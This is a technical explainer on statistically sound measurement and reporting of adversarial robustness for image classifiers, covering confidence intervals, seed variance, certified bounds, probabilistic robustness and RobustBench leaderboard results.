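A test set is a sample, and another sample from the same source would give a slightly different rate. If the n inputs are independent draws, a 95% confidence interval for the population rate is approximately

$$\hat r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval for a measured rate of 75% is ±0.85 points with 10,000 inputs and ±2.7 points with 1,000. Croce and Hein used the whole CIFAR-10 test set but only 1,000 ImageNet images, so the 27.6% rate they measured for an ImageNet network has an interval of ±2.8 points. A verifier is often too slow to run on more than 100 inputs, and with 100 inputs the interval for a rate near 50% is almost ±10 points.

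The formula is unreliable for small samples and for rates close to 0% or 100%. If none of 1,000 inputs fails, it gives an interval of zero width at 0%. But a true failure rate of 0.3% would still produce no failures about 5% of the time, since 0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05. The test therefore rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

*ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, uses a better formula, the Wilson interval, which gives sensible bounds even for small samples and rates near 0% or 100%. For five successes in ten, as in the example above, the Wilson interval runs from 24% to 76%. The study also reports a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, the exact calculation behind the 0.3% figure. It ran each attack with three random seeds on about 700 images per dataset and took the majority result for each image. Counting the three runs as separate trials would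 have tripled the apparent sample size without adding any images.

None of these intervals allows for errors that the search missed. AutoAttack gave the CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues a robust accuracy of 18.50%, with an interval of about ±0.8 points. Croce and colleagues then reran one of the four attacks with 30 random starts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%, a drop of about fifteen times the margin of error.

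### Comparing two networks on the same inputs

Suppose networks A and B both have robust accuracies near 50% on the same 10,000 images, with A one point ahead. If each network had been tested on its own random sample of 10,000 images, the interval for the difference would be about ±1.4 points, and A's lead could easily be due to chance. But they were tested on the same images, and the images on which both succeed or both fail contribute nothing to the difference.

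Say 450 images are robust only for A and 350 only for B. With b and c for these two counts, the difference and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives 1.0 ± 0.55 points, so A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of images. The calculation requires the result for every image, not just the two totals. *ARMOR++* uses McNemar's test, which is based on the same two counts, and corrects for making twelve comparisons, because more comparisons make a lucky result more likely.

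Errors that the attack misses can still reverse the ranking. If it missed errors on 150 of A's 450 images and on none of B's, B is actually ahead by half a point. A larger test set would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the ranking.

### One network or a training method

An interval calculated from images applies to one trained network, but researchers usually want to show that a training method is better. Training the same architecture again with a different random seed gives a different network.

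Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. The networks' clean accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test digits for each network. At ε = 0.007, it certified 54.3% of the digits on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. When the task was to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao also surveyed eleven papers on certified robustness, whose largest reported improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the papers gave confidence intervals.

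The MNIST figure comes from the range of ε where certified accuracy falls most steeply. The average fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so if one network's curve drops 0.001 earlier than another's, their rates differ by about 30 points. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, but papers on certified robustness often train networks to be easy to verify, and such networks may vary less.

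Some of the variation may also come from the verifier, which had five minutes per digit. Digits it could not decide in that time count as uncertified. The strongest attack Bastani and colleagues tried on their MNIST network changed the prediction for only 7.15% of the digits, at an ε about eleven times as large. Although the networks differ, this suggests that many of the uncertified digits were undecided rather than vulnerable.

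Le and Cao also split the 100 inputs in half and checked whether the networks that did well on one half did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was above 0.96, so the networks really differed in how many digits the verifier could certify. On the Mars pictures it was as low as 0.31, so the best seed on one set of pictures may have no advantage on another.

To compare training methods, a researcher should therefore repeat the training and calculate the interval from the runs. Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, did this for methods of choosing which images to label. He ran AutoAttack on all 5,000 validation images, recorded which ones survived, and then compared methods across six seeds, with each seed giving one difference. (The attacks left almost no correct predictions, as one would expect without adversarial training.) With differences $d_1, \dots, d_6$, whose mean is $\bar d$ and standard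 deviation $s_d$, the interval is

$$\bar d \pm 2.57\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt 6}$$

Testing more images makes each difference more precise, but the sample size is still six seeds. Alqithami points out that this limits what some tests can detect. One such test calculates how often a difference as large would arise if each seed's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Six seeds allow 2^6 = 64 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.031. After the usual correction for two or more comparisons, no result can reach the 0.05 level, however large the effect.

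### Limits from attacks and proofs

Proofs limit how much missed errors can change the measured rate. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 inputs. The network misclassifies 380 of them, either from the start or under attack. A verifier proves the condition for another 520, and the remaining 100 are undecided. The sample's true rate must lie between 52%, if every undecided input is vulnerable, and 62%, if every one is robust.

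If the proofs are correct, this range is certain to contain the true share for these 1,000 inputs, but it is not a confidence interval for other inputs from the same source. Certificates from randomised smoothing also have a small chance of being wrong. Allowing for sampling error at both ends widens the range for the population to about 49% to 65%. More test inputs would shrink the three points added on each side, but only a stronger attack or a better verifier can close the original ten-point gap.

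An evaluator should therefore report the three counts separately. The undecided inputs look like failures if the report gives only "52% certified", and like successes if it gives only "62% under attack". Croce and colleagues leave proofs out of their benchmark because the lower limits from proofs are usually much further from the true rate than the upper limits from attacks, especially for networks not trained for verification.

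### Counting perturbations instead of inputs

All the rates so far give each input a verdict of yes or no. Another approach is to ask what share of the perturbations in a ball leave the prediction correct. Researchers call this probabilistic robustness. For a random perturbation δ drawn from a distribution ω on the ball, it is

$$\text{PR}(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim \omega}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big]$$

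The name "probabilistic robustness" is ambiguous, as Mu and Lim note, because robust accuracy is also a probability. Robust accuracy is the probability that the classifier withstands every perturbation of a random input, whereas probabilistic robustness treats the perturbation as random too.

In the ten-point example, let δ be uniform over the square with ε = 0.2. At the point with margin 0.45, the prediction changes only if the noise lowers the score by at least 0.45, and the most it can lower it is 0.6. This happens in one corner covering 3.5% of the square, so PR is 96.5%. For the next three points, PR is 88.6%, 79.8% and 65%. It is 100% for the five robust points and 0% for the misclassified one. The average over all ten points is 83%, compared with a robust accuracy of 50%.

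The gap widens enormously with more inputs. Take a linear score with 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, and a weight of 1 on each. The worst perturbation moves every input by ε in the harmful direction and shifts the score by 3,072ε. If each input instead moves by an independent random amount between −ε and ε, most of the moves cancel. Each has a variance of ε²/3, so the standard deviation of the total shift is

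$$\varepsilon\sqrt{3072/3} = 32\varepsilon$$

If the margin is 200ε, an attacker needs only a fifteenth of the perturbation budget to change the prediction. Random noise would have to produce a shift of more than six standard deviations, which happens about once in five billion draws.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that robust accuracy never exceeds the average probabilistic robustness (PR) over the same inputs. If the classifier is correct throughout the ball around an input, that input counts as 1 in robust accuracy and its PR is also 1. Any other input counts as 0 in robust accuracy, and its PR is at least 0.

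A second statistic, ProbAcc(ρ), again counts each input as a pass or a fail. It is the share of inputs whose PR is at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is now the tolerated failure probability instead of the robust radius. With ρ = 0.05, six of the ten points pass.

### When random perturbations are the right test

Supporters of probabilistic robustness point out that many systems face noise, such as that from a camera's sensor, rather than an attacker searching for the worst perturbation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that such applications usually need the risk of an error to stay below some threshold, and that demanding zero risk is unrealistic. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, add that training against the worst case can be overly conservative and reduce ordinary accuracy too much. They propose requiring robustness to most perturbations instead of all.

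Anyone can also estimate PR without gradients by drawing random perturbations and counting errors, and the result has a confidence interval. Plain counting takes too many draws when the failure probability is very small. A method introduced by Webb and colleagues instead breaks a rare event into a sequence of more likely ones. For example, a probability of one in ten billion can be the product of ten probabilities of one in ten, each of which takes few draws to estimate.

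The result depends on the distribution ω, which Wang and colleagues object is usually unknown. Real noise may be stronger in the dark parts of a picture, and motion blur depends on how fast an object moves. The uniform and Gaussian noise used in most studies are only illustrations. Wang and colleagues propose searching a set of distributions for the one that gives the lowest PR. The choice of set determines how far the measure moves from random noise towards a deliberate attack. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation, and the search can pick a different distribution for each input, it can choose the worst perturbation for each input and the result equals robust accuracy.

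For security, the measure answers the wrong question, because an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random.

### What the benchmark of training methods found

Zhang, Wang and colleagues built PRBench to find out which training methods give high probabilistic robustness. The benchmark covers 222 networks, seven datasets and thirteen methods. Some of the methods train on random perturbations. One of these, CVaR, draws several perturbations of each image and concentrates on those with the highest loss. AT-PR, a hybrid method, uses PGD to look for the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors.

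The benchmark calculates accuracy under attack over all test images, but probabilistic robustness only over the images that a network initially classifies correctly. The table gives the benchmark's results for one CIFAR-10 architecture under uniform noise of two sizes. The columns for all images give probabilistic robustness multiplied by clean accuracy, so they count every initially misclassified image as a failure.

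| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Noise 0.03, correct images | Noise 0.03, all images | Noise 0.12, correct images | Noise 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 47.07% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 70.48% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32% | – | 99.41% | 92.8% | 85.32% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 88.7% | 68.27% | 61.4% |
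| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 86.1% | 95.46% | 82.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 94.85% | 79.5% |

At a perturbation size of 0.03, about the usual limit of 8/255, the ordinary network withstands 97.64% of random perturbations but none of the attacks. A high PR at this size therefore does not indicate whether a network can resist an attacker.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and usually does so better than methods designed for the purpose. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. With their denominator, the adversarially trained network leads every noise-trained one at both sizes, which supports their conclusion. When all images are counted, the order reverses at 0.03, and even the ordinary network is nine points ahead of the adversarially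 trained one. At 0.12, adversarial training is far ahead of training on uniform noise but level with training on Gaussian noise. For a user concerned only with small random noise, the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the gain in stability.

The benchmark's denominator excludes misclassified images by design. The code released with Robey and Chamon's paper included them in ProbAcc, and they were removed because a network that is "robustly wrong" deserves no credit. That is a good reason not to count a stable mistake as a success, but it doesn't justify dropping the image from the total, because the image can be kept and counted as a failure, as in robust accuracy.

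A network can also improve on one kind of robustness while getting worse on the other. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train on perturbations found by a noisy gradient search, and give less weight to those with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, their network withstood 80.62% of random perturbations at a scale of 0.2, compared with 77.03% for a network of the same architecture given standard adversarial training. Its accuracy under PGD was 32.53%, compared with 45.80%. The two networks' clean accuracies differed by less than half a percentage point, so the choice of denominator can't explain the difference.

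## Reading a reported rate

In July 2026, Bunzel described one network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Both figures come from RobustBench. The network is a WideResNet-94-16 (a convolutional network 94 layers deep and 16 times the basic width) with an add-on called MeanSparse.

### One score in detail

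The percentages are shares of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Before any attack, the network classified 9,360 of them correctly. AutoAttack could then change each colour value by up to 8/255, and any wrong class counted as a success. It succeeded on 1,832 of the 9,360 images and failed on the other 7,528, an attack success rate of 19.6%.

Another attack has since succeeded on some of those 7,528 images. *MeanSparse* (2024) introduced the add-on, which goes into an adversarially trained network. After the activation functions, it removes a feature's small deviations from its average value, on the theory that they matter little for accuracy but carry much of an attacker's perturbation. Where it does this, however, the feature stops responding to small changes in the input, which can leave an attack without useful gradients.

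RobustBench therefore also lists the result of Auto-PGD combined with BPDA, which replaces a missing gradient with a usable one. This attack lowered robust accuracy to 73.10%, so at least 218 of the 7,528 images had adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. The same network without the add-on, trained by Bartoldson and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The add-on appeared to raise that figure by 1.57 points under AutoAttack, but the network with the add-on is 0.61 points lower once the second attack is included.

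RobustBench shows the same reversal on CIFAR-100, and for a second CIFAR-10 network:

| Network given the add-on | Without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, Auto-PGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The comparison looks fair. AutoAttack already runs Auto-PGD on the original networks, and they contain no add-on for BPDA to work around.

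### What the leaderboard admits, and who leads

The leaderboard's organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the submitters' results. A second column gives the lowest robust accuracy from any evaluation, and in April 2026 the leaderboard ranked networks by that column. The network by Bartoldson and colleagues came first, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and a MeanSparse version of the same network came second.

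Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have generally zero gradients, use random numbers when they predict, or run an optimisation loop for each prediction. Such designs often mask gradients, so each would need its own adaptive attack. The exclusions make the scores more comparable, but they could keep out a defence that works. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and say they will relax the rules once a reliable standard test exists.

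Of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries under ℓ∞, only four have a best-known accuracy more than one point below their AutoAttack score. Three of them, including both MeanSparse networks, add a component to an existing robust network. The third network adds a block based on differential equations. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% on adversarial examples made on the underlying network, which is below the underlying network's 66.56%. Other attacks might lower the accuracy of more entries, since the leaderboard lists no attack beyond AutoAttack for most of them.

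For one entry, verification also proves that robust accuracy is at least 32.24%. AutoAttack gives 32.64%, so it missed errors on at most 40 of the 10,000 images. But this network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

A newer network may already beat the leaderboard's top entry, though the leaderboard did not include it in April 2026. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer, which uses attention instead of convolutions, trained partly on synthetic images. It reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, both higher than the top entry's. The score is plausible because the network's design has no obvious component that would block gradients, but the developers measured it themselves.

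*DIGN* (2026) reports an even higher AutoAttack score, 76.11%, from a much smaller network. This is 29 points above the score of a TRADES network of the same width. The method uses noise to adapt a network that is already robust. A wider version has 82.09% clean and 75.68% robust accuracy, so AutoAttack succeeded on less than 8% of the images the network had classified correctly. If the method draws new noise for every prediction, the leaderboard's rules exclude it. Either way, the gain is so large for a light modification that no one can rank the method beside the others until it has been tested with an attack designed for it.

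Scores from separate papers often come from different tests. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports one training method's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only three of AutoAttack's attacks on a quarter of the test images to save computation, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, a difference equal to a third of the apparent gain from MeanSparse.

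### The price in clean accuracy

A robust accuracy of 73% is more attractive if the network loses one point of clean accuracy to reach it than if it loses ten. Papers on robust networks rarely report this loss, so Bunzel calculated it for all 186 adversarially trained models in four of the leaderboard's settings. He compared each model with the best ordinary classifier on the same dataset and, for 184 of the models, also with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. The last three columns give the average loss in percentage points.

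| Setting | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against a similar architecture | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
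| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that model usually has a better architecture. Comparing each robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture removes this difference, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. For WideResNet-70-16, which many robust models use, Bunzel found no published ordinary accuracy and substituted that of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. On CIFAR-100, the loss is 3.5 points smaller with exact matches, but only ten models have one. The reference accuracies also come from papers with different training recipes, so a point or two of any loss may be unrelated to robustness.

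The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, while the best accuracy of ordinary models rose by only about 3.5 points.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose attackers perturb a share q of the inputs, an ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of clean inputs and no attacked ones right, and the robust classifier is the leaderboard's leader. The robust one gives more correct answers if

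$$0.9368\,(1-q) + 0.7371\,q > 0.995\,(1-q)$$

which holds when q is above about 7.3%. The leaderboard also lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy. Against that network, the threshold is only about 1.5%. Both thresholds would be higher if the true robust accuracy is below 73.71%, and the calculation treats all errors as equally costly.

### One point on a curve

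The rate at 8/255 is one point on the curve of robust accuracy against ε, and the curves of two classifiers can cross. Suppose all of one classifier's inputs have a robust radius of 9/255, while half of another's have a radius of 4/255 and the other half have a radius of 16/255. At 8/255, the first classifier has 100% robust accuracy and the second has 50%. At 10/255, the first has 0% and the second has 50%.

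Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models, using 1,000 images for each, and ranked them by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a range of ε values. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 models changed rank by at least five places across the range. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten changed rank by at least two places.

Rank changes can exaggerate small differences, because models with nearly equal accuracy swap places easily. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose order reversed under ℓ∞ above the standard ε. Most changes under that norm therefore seem to occur at smaller ε, where clean accuracy influences the ranking more.

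Robust accuracy at a single perturbation size can miss how models compare at other sizes. At 4/255, the two ImageNet models have robust accuracies of 53.9% and 45.2%, but the second overtakes the first at larger sizes. One index summarises the whole curve by dividing the area under it by the area under an ideal curve, which uses the largest distance that any model achieved for each image. The two models score 75.0% and 74.1% on this index.

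The index gives every ε equal weight, up to the value at which the ideal curve reaches zero, so no single ε has to be chosen. A constant prediction can therefore raise the index even at values of ε where a picture may no longer show its original class. The index also depends on which models are in the pool. The curve itself is more useful than the index to someone who knows which values of ε matter for an application.

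### What an average hides

A robust accuracy of 73% could mean 90% in eight of CIFAR-10's classes and 5% in the other two. A user who cares mostly about those two needs the rate for each class.

Weak spots can also be scattered through the data in ways that no class label reveals. The mislabelled training images that Jung and Szyller planted in CIFAR-10, which they call canaries, were meant to expose such spots. To choose the images, the researchers estimated the smallest margin an attacker could reach around each one from the margin m and its gradient:

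$$m(x) - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$$

This is the linear approximation behind FGSM, applied to the margin. The 500 images with the lowest values were each given the wrong label to which a reference network assigned the highest probability.

The adversarially trained network learned the wrong label for 337 of the 500. The attack reversed 307 of those mistakes, or 91.10%, and an ε of 4/255 was enough for most of them. Jung and Szyller define the 36.82% success rate on ordinary test images by a targeted attack, but it is almost the same as the untargeted rate of 36.78% implied by the network's clean accuracy of 81.16% and robust accuracy of 51.31%.

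An attack could make 36.82% of the network's correct predictions on test images wrong, and could correct 91.10% of the wrong labels it learned for training images. A mislabelled picture of a cat lies among many correctly labelled cats, so the network has probably learned the wrong label only in a small region around that picture, and a small change in the right direction moves the picture out of that region.

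The choice of images near a boundary seems to explain less of the gap. When the researchers picked both the images and the wrong labels at random, the network learned only 15 of the 500 wrong labels, but the attack still reversed 12 of them. With random images and the most likely wrong label, the attack reversed 57 of 67. These few images may be unusual, since the network did not learn the wrong labels for most of the others.

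The denominator also affects the comparison between training methods. The attack reversed learned mistakes on 63% of the 500 planted images for the network trained with TRADES and 61% for the other network. As a share of learned mistakes alone, the rates were 64.29% and 91.10%, which makes the TRADES network look much sturdier. These rates differ more because the TRADES network had learned more of the wrong labels (98%).

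In the audit, a network with randomised smoothing had an average certified ℓ2 radius of 0.449 around ordinary images and 0.061 around canaries, the planted weak spots. No attack succeeded inside a certified ball. The certified radii were correctly smaller around the canaries, but the overall rate of 65% did not reveal these weak spots.

### How far the rate could rise

On the leaderboard, the network by Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy. A model from October 2020 reached 65.87%, one from 2023 reached 71.07%, and the current leader reached 73.71% in 2024 using 300 million synthetic training images.

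Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to training runs of different sizes and forecast that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 will rise slowly and level off at about 90%. From their small study with three raters, they estimated that human accuracy on attacked images also levels off near 90%, because some perturbations change what the picture appears to show. A classifier that scored far above that level would have to give the original label to pictures that people see as something else.

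The forecast extrapolates well beyond the networks trained in the paper, and it assumes the same general method of adversarial training with synthetic data. The estimate for humans is rough too, because it uses perturbations designed to fool a network, not people.

Progress since then has been slow, as the forecast implies. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the 2024 network as first on CIFAR-10 in June 2026, and the transformer by Wu and colleagues is only 1.26 points better. But Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so fewer submissions may explain part of the slowdown.

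*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a classifier using both the images produced by a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and the generator's internal representations. Both clean and robust accuracy improved on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more, a result that could not be forecast from size alone.

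### Changes outside the ball

A rate measured under one norm is a poor guide to the rate under another. The table shows robust accuracy for five of the CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested. Each value is the lower of the results from AutoAttack and their largest ensemble.

| Norm used in training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 67.8% | 70.3% | 10.4% |
| ℓ2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
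| ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 35.5% | 58.9% | 40.3% |
| ℓ0 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |

The ℓ∞ model would rank near the top of the usual leaderboard, but an attacker who concentrates the changes on fewer values can defeat it on almost nine images in ten. The model trained against three norms at once had more even results, but the ℓ2 model did better under every norm in the table. The models also differ in size and training data, so the training norm does not explain all of these differences.

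Evaluators have to test rotations, fog and changes of lighting separately, because these usually take a photograph far outside the standard ball. Croce and colleagues keep separate leaderboards for natural corruptions, averaging accuracy over several types and strengths. These evaluations don't include a search for the worst case, so their scores are not comparable with robust accuracy. Resistance to one kind of change also does not always carry over to others. Zimmerli and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning helped networks cope with structural variations in images but not with different colour distributions.

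Many attackers have no reason to stay inside an ε-ball, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They looked for realistic situations in which an attacker must start from a given input and make only imperceptible changes, and found few convincing ones. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and one who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can usually crop it, add a border or choose another picture.

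An attacker who can choose any image may not need to perturb it, because the top network on the leaderboard misclassifies about one in sixteen unaltered test images. The network's robust accuracy of 73.71% also offers much less protection against an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success. For five randomly chosen images, the network withstands every attack with probability 0.7371^5 ≈ 0.22, so the attacker has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

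Researchers who use norm balls have answered that security is only one reason to study them. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019 that worst-case tests are also useful for showing how a system can fail and how much its perception differs from a person's. RobustBench lists other uses, including transfer learning and making networks easier to interpret. These are good reasons to measure robustness within a ball, but the objection about security remains. To estimate how a deployed filter would fare, an evaluator has to start from what its attackers can do.

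### What a report must state

A reader needs the following to interpret a robustness rate:

- **The allowed changes:** the norm, ε, the scale of the input values, and any limits on valid inputs.
- **The test inputs:** how many there were, how the evaluator chose them, and whether the rate covers all of them or only those initially classified correctly.
- **The search:** the attack's name and implementation, its loss, steps and restarts, and what the evaluator did to adapt it to the defence.
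- **The counts:** how many inputs the model got wrong before the attack, how many more the attack broke, how many have a proof, and how many remain undecided.
- **The curve:** robust accuracy at several values of ε, including one large enough that the attack should always succeed.
- **The model:** its architecture, its training data (including synthetic images), the perturbations used in training, and any randomness in its predictions.
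- **The comparison:** the clean accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture and data, and the variation between training runs if the claim is about a training method.
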